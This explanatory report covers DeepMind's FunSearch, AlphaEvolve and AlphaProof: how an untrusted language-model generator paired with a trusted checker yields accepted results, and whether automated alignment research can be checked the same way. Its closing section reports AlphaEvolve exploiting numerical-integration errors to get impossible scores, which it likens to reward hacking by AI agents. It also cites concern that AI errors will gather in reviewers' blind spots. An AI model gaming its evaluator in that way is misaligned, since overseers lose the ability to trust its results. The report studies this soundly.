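# FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof: machine discoveries accepted through automatic checking, and whether alignment research can work the same way

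## What does it mean to accept a discovery because a program checked it?

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof are AI systems that Google DeepMind built to solve problems in mathematics and computer science. In each system, a neural network proposes candidate answers, many of them wrong, and a separate conventional program tests each one and discards the failures. Mathematicians accepted the results because the answers passed the test, so nobody had to trust the network. This interests AI safety researchers because they may soon have to rely on research done by AI systems that they have no independent reason to trust.

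The three systems appeared within a year and a half. On 14 December 2023, *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) announced a system that writes short programs. On 25 July 2024, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) presented AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, although *Nature* published the full method only in November 2025. On 14 May 2025, *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced FunSearch's successor, which rewrites whole files of code.

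### An untrusted generator and a trusted check

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It writes falsehoods as fluently as truths, so the wording of an answer does little to help readers tell them apart. In the FunSearch paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) call these plausible errors confabulations and count them among the obstacles to using language models for scientific discovery. FunSearch uses a separate program to catch the errors, without making the model itself more truthful.

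*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the two halves of AlphaEvolve, a generator and an evaluator. The generator is a language model that alters some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator is deterministic code, usually supplied by the user, that runs each altered program and scores it. Suppose the task is to draw as many lines as possible between 50 points without making a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. The evaluator counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden triangle or loop. This script is short enough for a person to read in full, unlike the billions of numbers inside a neural network.

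The generator in such a system can be fairly poor. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a slower one with better output, drew about a million samples from it, and found that their results did not depend much on which model they used, as long as it had been trained on enough code. The system discarded programs that ran too long or returned invalid output. Better generators find more. Georgiev and colleagues report that on one harder problem a cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. But while the model's quality affects how much passes the check, whether those results are correct depends only on the check.

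*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) explains the principle in terms of an untrusted finder and a small trusted checker. A mistake by the finder can make a check fail but cannot get a false statement past the checker. The paper says this matters more now than it did in 2023 because there are more results to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once, more than human referees could read in any reasonable time. About 42 per cent of the main results came with versions in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the rest could have issues.

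This helps only when checking a solution is much easier than finding one, as is true of many problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe such problems as "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve", and Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, call the difference the generator-verifier gap. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, is built on this gap and has 113 mostly unsolved problems, each with a checking program. But "checking" covers several different activities, and what we can claim from a pass depends on which of them the program performs.

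### Confirming an object, checking a proof, measuring on test cases

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is not prime, but he could not find its factors. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in October 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole calculated the number on one side of a blackboard and multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on the other. The two results agreed, and he sat down without having spoken. He later said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Checking them took him less than an hour with chalk, and a computer can do it almost instantly.

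The pair of factors is a certificate, an object that lets anyone confirm a claim quickly. Cole's reputation didn't matter, because the multiplication would have come out the same if he had guessed the factors or got them from a language model that often produces false answers.

No such object could settle the claim that there are infinitely many primes, or in other words that for every whole number n some prime is larger than n. A computer can confirm this for n = 10 and for n = 10 million, and infinitely many cases will remain. A proof deals with them all together:

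1. Multiply the whole numbers from 1 to n, which gives n!, and add 1.
2. Let p be the smallest prime that divides n! + 1.
3. If p were n or smaller, it would be one of the numbers in the product, so it would divide n! as well.
4. It would then divide the difference between n! + 1 and n!, which is 1. No prime divides 1.
5. So p is larger than n.

For n = 5 the sum is 121, and its smallest prime factor is 11. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on AlphaProof, uses the step of taking the smallest prime factor to illustrate a single move in a Lean proof. A proof checker is a program that takes an argument like this one, written in a formal language, and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. In Lean, a small component called the kernel makes the final check. A finite computation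 can verify a claim about infinitely many numbers because the checker goes through the finite text of the proof and doesn't check the individual cases.

Measuring performance on test cases is the most familiar kind of check, and the weakest. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few equal-sized bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to develop a different rule on a set of generated examples, and compared the two rules on four standard datasets. On the dataset with the most items, best fit used 4.94 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the new rule used 2.47 per cent more.

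Those figures are exact and anyone can reproduce them, but they apply only to those datasets. The claim that the new rule will also save bins in a particular warehouse is a prediction, and its reliability depends on how closely the warehouse's items resemble the test items. The rule kept its advantage on larger problems than those used in training, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee savings on an arbitrary stream of items.

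Checking that two numbers agree to many digits is a test and does not prove that they are equal. Some HorizonMath problems ask for an exact formula for a constant that people know only as a long decimal, and the checking program accepts a formula that agrees with the decimal to 20 digits, or to as many as people have verified. Wang and colleagues call the accepted formulas high-confidence conjectures until someone proves them, because different numbers can agree very closely. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is not a whole number, but it differs from 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth.

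Eigner and colleagues base a wording rule on these differences. They allow "proved" only for a general proof or an exact certificate, prescribe "checked on examples" when a program has tried particular cases, and keep "numerically supported" for evidence from approximate calculation. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, says that when a program or proof passes its check, people may claim that it satisfies the stated constraints, but may not automatically claim to have explained why it works.

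### "There is" and "for every"

The difference between a certificate and a proof comes from a difference between two kinds of claim. A single example settles an existence claim (that an object with certain properties exists), but no number of favourable cases settles a universal claim (that every case has some property). For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

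A single counterexample can still refute a universal claim. Wang and colleagues mention a recent one, an explicit counterexample in three dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when one polynomial map can undo another. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produced the counterexample.

A record-breaking construction usually proves that something exists but leaves open whether something better does. FunSearch's best-known result is a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, larger than any such set known before. The list of points proves that the largest possible set has at least 512 members. Proving that no set of 513 exists would mean ruling out every set of that size. The grid is finite, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities at around 3 to the power 1,600, which is too many to try.

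One result from Georgiev and colleagues began with evidence from particular cases and ended with a proof covering all of them. In what they call generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that solves a problem for any size n, but the evaluator can score that program only on a limited range of sizes. AlphaEvolve found a promising general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem in geometry, but at first only test cases supported it. Deep Think, another Google system, then derived a proof that the construction is correct, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, where the checker accepted it.

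In *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, the philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) examined three celebrated computer results, including one from FunSearch. Each had the logical form "there is a number that passes this test", which a machine can settle by trying candidates until one passes. They saw the prevalence of such existence claims as a limit on what machines had achieved, and argued that finding proofs in general would stay hard for computers for the same reasons it is hard for people. AI systems have since gone well beyond existence results. For example, Wang and colleagues list a proof by an unreleased Claude model of a result about more than two thirds of the infinitely many nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

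The logic in Dean and Naibo's paper is more convincing than its pessimism, and it clarifies what a proof checker does. The claim that a formal statement has a proof from given axioms is an existence claim, and the proof is its certificate. So a universal claim can also have a certificate, if a proof exists and someone finds it. We learn much less from a failed search, because there may be no proof or the search may have stopped too early, and no algorithm can tell which in every case. A checker can therefore confirm a proof that a generator finds, but it can't settle the question when the generator finds none.

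### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out whether they do. The second problem is separate because a system that behaves well in every test might behave differently in a situation nobody tested. The field includes experiments in which researchers train a model and measure its behaviour, theoretical work on what training can and cannot guarantee, and broad judgements such as whether the evidence about a system is strong enough to justify releasing it.

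Many people in the field hope to hand much of this work to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this as a leading proposal for aligning artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. AI agents would do a growing share of the research as their abilities improve. The proposal is attractive because copies of a model can work in parallel around the clock, and the research workforce would get better along with the systems it studies.

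The AI systems that would do alignment research may themselves be untrustworthy. If people could already tell which AI systems to trust, much of the alignment problem would be solved. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof suggest a way around this, because their results can be checked automatically. The rest of this report considers whether an AI needs to be trustworthy if people can check its answers.

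It does not matter how someone found the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, because multiplication will expose any wrong answer, however many guesses are tried. Researchers at the AI Security Institute doubt that alignment research is like that, even when the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. They point to "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways. On such tasks the check is a human opinion, and they expect the agents' mistakes to collect where reviewers are least likely to notice them, because training and selection favour whatever reviewers approve. If a reviewer with a blind spot is given a million drafts of a safety argument, some will probably contain mistakes that fall within it, and the reviewer will pass those drafts.

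## How did FunSearch find a larger cap set, and what did its evaluator confirm?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues applied FunSearch to four problems. FunSearch became famous for its work on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three on a line.

### Points with no three on a line

Each point of the grid is a list of n numbers, and every number is 0, 1 or 2. With n = 2 there are nine points, laid out like the squares of a noughts-and-crosses board. Three points lie on a line when, in each position of the list, their values are either all the same or all different. Some of these lines don't look straight on the board, because they run off one edge and come back on the opposite side. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. The card game Set is the case n = 4. Each of its 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and a cap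 set is a collection of cards that contains no "set". The largest such collection has 20 cards.

Any two points determine the third point on their line. In each coordinate, the third point has the same value as the other two if they agree, and the remaining value if they differ. For example, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form six pairs, whose third points are (0,2), (2,0), (2,2), (2,2), (2,1) and (1,2). None of these is among the original four, so the four points are a cap set. The list includes every other point on the board, so adding any fifth point would complete a line.

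Mathematicians have proved the maximum size only up to n = 6, where it is 112. For n = 8 the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

### One round of the search

People wrote most of the program that found the 512 points. Its fixed part, the skeleton, is a greedy procedure that sorts the points of the grid from highest to lowest priority, then adds each one unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set. The skeleton leaves open only the function that computes a point's priority. The starting version of that function returns 0 for every point, so all the points tie and the procedure takes them in their existing order. If that is dictionary order, the result is the 2⁸ = 256 points that use only two of the three values.

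The procedure never adds a point that completes a line, so a poor priority function produces a small but valid cap set. The evaluator still tests the finished set separately and returns its number of points, or nothing if it finds a line.

A round of the search goes like this:

1. FunSearch takes two earlier priority functions from its stock, favouring high scores, and writes them out with the lower-scoring one first, under the names "version 0" and "version 1". Below them it puts the bare opening line of a "version 2".
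2. The language model, a Google code-writing model called Codey, continues the text and so writes the missing function. It produces four different continuations for each prompt.
3. An evaluator puts each new function into the skeleton and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the program off the internet. In the cap set runs each program had 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory.
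4. FunSearch discards any function that crashes, exceeds the limits, yields no valid set, or works by calling one of the older versions in its prompt. The rest go into the stock with their scores.

The model itself learns nothing from this. Its parameters stay fixed throughout, and all the progress accumulates in the stock of programs.

A search that always builds on its best program can get stuck on an idea that leads no further. To prevent this, FunSearch keeps ten separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it wipes the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the top program of a randomly chosen surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs that get identical scores on every test input. It then picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T starts at 0.1, falls towards zero over 30,000 programs,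 and jumps back up. At T = 0.1, one extra point of score makes a group about 22,000 times as likely to supply the next prompt. Within the chosen group, shorter programs are more likely to be picked.

### Checking the 512 points

The winning priority function is a few dozen lines of odd-looking arithmetic. For example, it multiplies a point's score by 1.5 if certain entries match and by 0.5 if certain others do. Nobody has to understand the function to check the result, because running the skeleton with it once produces an explicit list of 512 points that can be checked on its own.

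The list of 512 points contains 130,816 pairs. For each pair, a computer works out the third point on the line through them and looks it up in a table that marks which of the 6,561 grid points belong to the set. That takes eight small calculations per pair, or about a million in total, which an ordinary laptop finishes in moments. A person checking one pair a minute would need about 2,200 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. If all 512 points are different and no third point is in the set, the check proves, as rigorously as a written proof would, that the largest cap set in dimension 8 has at least 512 points.

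That conclusion would hold even if the model, the islands and the sandbox were all full of bugs. The checking routine is only a few lines long, and a sceptic can write another one without looking at Google DeepMind's.

The pair check confirms that there are no lines but doesn't show why. It helped that FunSearch had produced a program and not just the points. The program puts the points in an order, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the first 128 contained no zeros. They then saw that the code repeatedly compared entries in mirrored positions, and used this to work out an explicit recipe. The set consists of four blocks of 128 points. The first block, for example, contains the 128 of the 256 points without zeros in which at least two of three mirrored pairs match. The researchers also noted a strong resemblance to the 112-point set in dimension 6 that Raymond Hill described in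 1973.

An explanation came three years later in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026), which gives a general way to enlarge certain symmetric cap sets by two dimensions. If the old set has s points, and c of them have zeros in two particular positions, the new set has 4(s + c) points. Hill's set has s = 112 and c = 16, so the new set has 4 × 128 = 512 points. Up to a change of coordinates, it is the FunSearch set. The same method turns a classical 236-point set in dimension 7 into a 1,104-point set in dimension 9, where the record had been 1,082. The two outer layers of that set are copies of the FunSearch set. Holden used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for exploration, coding and drafting. He ran exact pair checks on his sets but also gives ordinary proofs that don't depend on those checks.

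In dimension 8 itself, Holden's table of records still shows 512 in November 2026.

### Four runs out of 140

Only 4 of the 140 runs reached 512 points. Because the check is exact, the 136 failures add to the computation the discovery took but give no reason to doubt it. With a noisy measurement, a few successes in 140 attempts would be likely by chance alone. *QUBE* (2024), a later variant of the method, reran FunSearch on other hardware with a different model and beat that rerun by 16 points in dimension 8. Since nobody is known to have passed 512, the rerun presumably got no further than the old record of 496.

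Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time. They used a related task, a search for a particular collection of 3,003 lists of numbers, and ran each version five times. The complete system found the whole collection in two of its five runs, and a version with only one earlier function in each prompt found it in one. The system never found it without the islands, without the feedback of good programs into new prompts, or without the skeleton. Removing the feedback or the skeleton hurt performance the most.

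They also replaced Codey with StarCoder, a freely available model. It never found the full collection, but its partial ones were still good enough to beat a record set by people. Then they removed the language model altogether and altered the programs at random, using a list of edits they had written and tuned by hand. This did better than they had expected, but it stalled, and no run came within 240 of the full 3,003 even after more than 50 million programs. They estimated that an experiment with two million programs would cost between $800 and $1,400 to reproduce.

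### How fast cap sets grow

The 512-point cap set is a record only in dimension 8. Mathematicians care more about the growth rate, a number C such that the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ points when n is large. If you join the coordinates of every point of a cap set in n dimensions to those of every point of one in m dimensions, you get a cap set in n + m dimensions whose size is the product of the two sizes. Repeating this with copies of one n-dimensional cap set of s points shows that C is at least s^(1/n). Hill's 112 points in 6 dimensions give a lower bound of about 2.1955. FunSearch's 512 points in 8 dimensions give only about 2.1810, so they did not improve the lower bound on C.

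The improvement came from a different search, for admissible sets. These are collections of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s that describe how to combine small cap sets more efficiently than by plain joining. Any three lists in the collection must have some position where their values are 0, 1 and 2, or where exactly two of them are 0. Fred Tyrrell's *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022) used this approach to reach a lower bound of 2.2180. FunSearch raised the bound to 2.2184 by finding a larger admissible set in 12 dimensions.

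The bigger gain came after people read the program. It treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and rotating the entries within a group did not change its output, a symmetry nobody had asked for. Fewer than 1 per cent of the full admissible sets of that size have this symmetry, yet all three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets. This made the search space far smaller, so FunSearch could search in higher dimensions, and it reached 2.2202 with a partial admissible set of 237,984 lists in 24 dimensions.

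The bound of 2.2202 depends on more human work than the cap set of size 512. A set of 237,984 lists has about 2.2 quadrillion triples, far too many to test one by one in a search. Because of the symmetry, a program can work with a much shorter list of generators, each standing for up to 2,187 lists. A theorem proved by hand guarantees that if the generators pass, the full set is admissible, and an older argument converts an admissible set into a bound on C. So the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the accepted result to be correct, includes the theorem and the older argument as well as a program.

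FunSearch's record of 512 still stands, but its growth-rate record has been beaten. *\(X\)-evolve* (2025), another search driven by a language model, raised the rate to 2.2203 with more than 1.2 million lists in 27 dimensions. Naslund then announced 2.22175. Lu's *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (November 2026) claimed 2.2292, which would improve on Naslund's figure by more than three times as much as FunSearch improved on Tyrrell's. Lu's argument combines a long written proof with a computer enumeration, and other mathematicians will need to check both before the number is as secure as the earlier ones.

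The approach FunSearch took has known limits. Tyrrell calculated that with his six-dimensional building blocks, even an unlimited supply of admissible sets could not raise the lower bound beyond about 2.233, and he did not expect computer searches for more of them to raise it significantly. FunSearch covered about a seventh of the distance from his record to that ceiling. Hametner and Tyrrell have since proved, in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026), that no single finite cap set gives the true growth rate by plain joining, because a better one always exists in higher dimensions. The best known upper bound on C, which Ellenberg and Gijswijt published in 2017, is about 2.755.

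### Bin packing

FunSearch's bin-packing rules have only the weaker kind of support, measurements on test problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one rule on 20 generated problems, each with 120 items of size 20 to 100 and bins that held 150. They selected the best rule on 20 larger problems of the same kind, then tested it on standard datasets with the same bin capacity and range of item sizes. They evolved other rules for items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which fits many real scheduling jobs. On one such problem with 100,000 items, the best-fit heuristic used 3.79 per cent more bins than the theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03 per cent more.

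This search was much more dependable than the one for cap sets, though it gave a weaker claim. On the Weibull problems, all ten runs beat best fit, averaging an excess of 0.44 per cent to its 3.90.

The evolved rule puts an item into the fullest available bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise tends to leave a larger space. Best fit often leaves gaps of 18 or 19, which no item can fill because the smallest in these datasets has size 20. The evolved rule avoids such gaps. But if some items had size 10, a gap of 18 would be useful, and there would be less reason to avoid it. The evaluator rewarded the rule for suiting this range of sizes, and its score does not measure whether it is a better rule in general.

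Later tests went beyond the original datasets. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared five rules evolved with language models, including FunSearch's, with five designed by people, on a large collection of benchmarks. One of the evolved rules it prints uses fixed cut-offs for the space left in a bin, at 3, 5, 7, 9, 12 and upwards, which seem to fit one particular mix of items. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) points out that the original work and its successors considered only two distributions of item sizes, and cites work from the same year showing that the evolved rules fail to generalize to other settings. *QUBE* soon improved on FunSearch's results on the original datasets too, reporting between 11 and 42 per cent fewer excess bins.

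A search for bad cases can produce stronger claims about the same rules, since a single bad input shows that a rule can do that badly. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) used FunSearch to find such inputs. For best fit, it found one on which the result was 1.497 times the optimum, up from the previous record of 1.3. On several other problems, experts read the program that generated the bad input and modified it by hand to get a stronger bound, sometimes one with a general proof.

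### Ernest Davis's criticism

The most thorough criticism of FunSearch came from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, within a month of its publication. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) called the results moderately interesting and the publicity absurd. FunSearch had raised the lower bound on the growth rate by 0.0022, leaving it more than 0.5 below the upper bound. The problem was still unsolved, but *Technology Review* had written that Google DeepMind used a language model to "crack a famous unsolved problem". Davis also saw "essentially zero reason" to expect the technique to help with society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges, as the company's blog post had suggested it would.

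Davis also objected to the impression that a language model had been doing mathematics. The model receives two short functions and writes a third that resembles them, about a million times over. Davis argued that it is never given the problem it is working on, so even a machine with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use it. He overstates this slightly, because the prompt keeps the specification's opening line, "Finds large cap sets", though it drops the rest of the skeleton. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues also believe that the model makes little use of the problem's context. They describe it as a source of varied, well-formed programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

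Davis gave Jordan Ellenberg, the cap set expert among the paper's authors, 99.99 per cent of the credit for the symmetry discovery. He also disputed the claim that the skeleton leaves FunSearch the part that is usually hardest to come up with. He thought a good skeleton was harder to invent than a good priority function, and easier to get wrong, so it made sense not to have the model write the skeleton.

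The ablations support his view that the skeleton was important, since no run succeeded without it. His argument is weaker for the 512 points, because the skeleton was, as he notes with surprise, the simplest possible greedy algorithm. A student could write it in an afternoon, and with the starting priority function it reaches only 256 points, so the rest came from the search. People deserve the credit for guessing that a greedy procedure with a priority for each point could reach a record at all. The 2.2202 result is a more even collaboration, because a person recognized the symmetry in the program and rewrote the search around it, and the next program found the set.

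Davis was struck by how well random edits did without a language model. He obtained figures from the FunSearch team for its best run on the 3,003-list task. That run started 1,161 lists short of the target and was 468 short after 840 calls to the model, whereas random editing needed more than a million attempts to get within 800 lists of the target.

Some of his questions are still good. He asked which other problems the team had tried but left out of the paper. The answer wouldn't affect the 512-point result, but readers need it to judge how often the method works. He declined to guess whether there would be more exchanges like Ellenberg's, though he noted that several past successes of AI in mathematics had no sequels. He felt that FunSearch was among the least promising approaches in the field. Later work counts against that view. Experts have since read and improved FunSearch's programs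 on several other problems, and Google DeepMind has built AlphaEvolve, which doesn't need a skeleton with a single open function.

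## What did AlphaEvolve's evaluators confirm, and how did the search exploit them?

AlphaEvolve runs the same loop as FunSearch but lifts most of its limits. FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of hundreds of lines in any programming language. It can also try to raise several scores at once. FunSearch's evaluator had to finish within about 20 minutes on a single processor, while Google DeepMind considers it feasible to use around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, to evaluate one AlphaEvolve program. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of language model samples, where FunSearch needed millions.

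### Evolving a search

A user gives AlphaEvolve an evaluator, a working but possibly crude program, and a description of the problem. Comments in the code mark the only parts the model may change. Each prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores and can include equations or whole research papers, so Ernest Davis's complaint that FunSearch's model never saw the problem does not apply to AlphaEvolve. The model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find in the file and the text to replace it with. The evaluator can test a new program on easy cases first and run the cases that need more computation only if it does well.

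AlphaEvolve's results depend on the choice of model, while FunSearch's hardly did. In tests on matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve's results got worse when Google DeepMind replaced the mix of two Gemini models with a single small one, took the background information out of the prompt, allowed edits to only one part of the program, or gave the model the same starting program every time.

The bigger change is that AlphaEvolve's programs often search for an object, whereas FunSearch's programs built one, such as a cap set, directly. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each program starts with the best object found so far and has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on it. Its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow, compute-intensive call to the language model can therefore produce a program that tries millions of objects using little compute. Programs that make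 large changes tend to score best early on, and programs that make fine adjustments score best later.

The record object may come from a chain of such programs, none of which could have produced it from scratch. This doesn't affect the check, but people learn less from the code. Jordan Ellenberg found a symmetry by reading FunSearch's code. Programs from search mode are much harder to interpret, though people can still study the objects.

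### Forty-eight multiplications

The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the product is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

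The method consists of 48 terms. Each term is the product of two weighted sums, one of the 16 entries of the first matrix and one of the 16 entries of the second. Each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these 48 products. So each term has 48 weights (16 for each input matrix and 16 for the answer), and the whole method is a list of 2,304 numbers.

To check the list, a program goes through all 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations of one entry from the first matrix, one from the second and one from the answer. For each combination, it multiplies the three matching weights within every term and adds up the 48 results. The total must be 1 if the first entry is in row i and column j, the second in row j and column k, and the answer's entry in row i and column k. Otherwise it must be 0, so exactly 64 of the totals must be 1.

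If all the totals match the required values, the method is correct for every one of the infinitely many pairs of 4×4 matrices. This is because the totals are the coefficients in a formula, and two such formulas with the same coefficients always give the same result. A finite calculation can therefore prove this without a proof checker.

The totals must match exactly, but an optimizer that works with decimals will produce numbers like 0.9999998. So Google DeepMind's evaluator rounds every weight to the nearest whole or half number before testing the method. After rounding, you could double all the weights and work in whole numbers, with totals of 8 in place of 1. The prompt asked for solutions close to whole numbers, and one of AlphaEvolve's edits added a penalty that pulled weights towards multiples of one half.

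The evolved program was an optimizer. People supplied a simple standard one, and 15 successive edits changed how it started, how much random noise it added and how it limited large weights. The evaluator recorded the smallest number of terms each program reached and how many of its random starting points reached that number. A program could therefore score higher by reaching an old record more reliably, which let the search make progress before it found a new record.

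Saving one multiplication matters because larger matrices can be split into blocks and the method applied again at each level. Multiplying two square matrices with 4ᵏ rows this way takes 48ᵏ multiplications, so the count grows as the number of rows raised to the power log 48 / log 4, about 2.79. The exponent for Strassen's method is log 7 / log 2, about 2.81. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the new method uses about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Methods with exponents near 2.37 exist, but they are faster only for matrices far larger than anyone uses.

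The check cannot establish that the method was new. Google DeepMind announced an improvement on the best algorithm known "in this setting", and a lot depends on the setting. Shmuel Winograd had a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications in 1968. It uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each of the 16 entries needs two products of the bracketed kind, which makes 32. Each correction depends on only one of the matrices, so entries can share them, and they add 16 more products, for a total of 48. But the identity requires y₂x₂ to equal x₂y₂, which is true for numbers but not for matrix blocks in general. Winograd's trick can't be repeated on blocks, so it doesn't lower the exponent. Google DeepMind's white paper mentions such methods in a footnote, but the announcement omits them. AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, reached 47 multiplications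 in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaEvolve's method offers no saving for real matrices because its weights are complex. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, which outweighs the saving of one multiplication in 49. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into a 48-multiplication method with rational weights. No proof is known that 48 is the minimum. The minimum is still unknown even for 3×3 matrices, where the best known method takes 23.

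Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve matched the record for 38, beat it for 14 and fell short for two. The evaluator may have caused one of the failures. AlphaEvolve needed 108 multiplications to multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×9 matrix, and the record is 104. A. V. Smirnov, who found the record solution, suggested in his paper's title that it might be irreducibly irrational, and an evaluator that rounds every weight to the nearest half would reject such a solution.

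### Sixty-seven problems

AlphaEvolve was tried on many problems besides matrix multiplication. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that it had matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved it on 20 per cent. Georgiev and colleagues then published the details of 67 problems, including failures and some problems they had tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved it in several. The team had picked problems that can be stated as a search for a good object, so we can't infer from these proportions how well AlphaEvolve would do on open problems in general.

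Many improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one so that all touch it and none overlap, one more than the previous record. Other improvements were larger, and some required help from the researchers. One problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record until the researchers gave it code for a classical construction, after which it lowered the relevant constant from 2.6571 to 2.6390. In another case, the researchers told AlphaEvolve only that a better construction was possible, and it soon found one. Experts in a problem always got much better results with the system than other users did.

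On the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, where mathematicians have proved that the best constant is about 1.5675, AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 by itself and about 1.533 with hints. It also searched for counterexamples to the Sendov, Crouzeix and Sidorenko conjectures and found none, which is only weak evidence that the conjectures are true. Its quick successes on some famous inequalities are not very informative either, because it guessed the right type of function within an iteration or two, and the researchers think the language model recognized the problem.

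One search exposed a human mistake. The team believed it had found every pair of constants for which a certain inequality about the roots of polynomials holds. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, but it found none for some of them. The polynomials it did find suggested why. The team's argument was tight only when all the roots had the same absolute value. But the roots must also add up to zero, and an odd number of real roots that are all a or −a can't do that unless a is zero. The team stated the missing cases as conjectures, and Quanyu Tang later proved them.

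The finite field Kakeya problem shows how far such a pipeline could go, since AlphaEvolve's construction went to Deep Think and then to AlphaProof. The problem is set in a grid whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to find one with as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build a set for any p, and the evaluator averaged each program's scores over many large primes.

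In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found several new constructions. One of them, which works whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4, has ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points. With p = 5 the formula gives 53 of the grid's 125 points, which matches a direct count. Whenever Deep Think derived a formula, the researchers checked it this way for several primes, and a match gave them some confidence in Deep Think's proof. AlphaProof could put one of these proofs into Lean because the proof was elementary and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained everything it needed.

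In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which were too difficult for AlphaProof. It also gave only an approximate size for the set, so there was no exact formula to compare with a count. The researchers had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. In all three cases, the new sets improve on only the smaller terms of the earlier formulas.

### How the search exploited loose evaluators

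Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in an evaluator to raise the score without improving the mathematics. Alignment researchers call this reward hacking, and it also happens when AI agents run alignment experiments.

The clearest case was the first problem the team tried. You take a function f, slide a copy of it sideways by a distance t between 0 and 1, multiply the copy by the original, and measure the area under the result. The score is the smallest such area for any t, divided by the square of the area under f. Earlier work had proved that the best possible score is between 0.37 and 0.411. The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always eventually found a highly irregular function for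 which errors in these estimates produced an impossibly high score.

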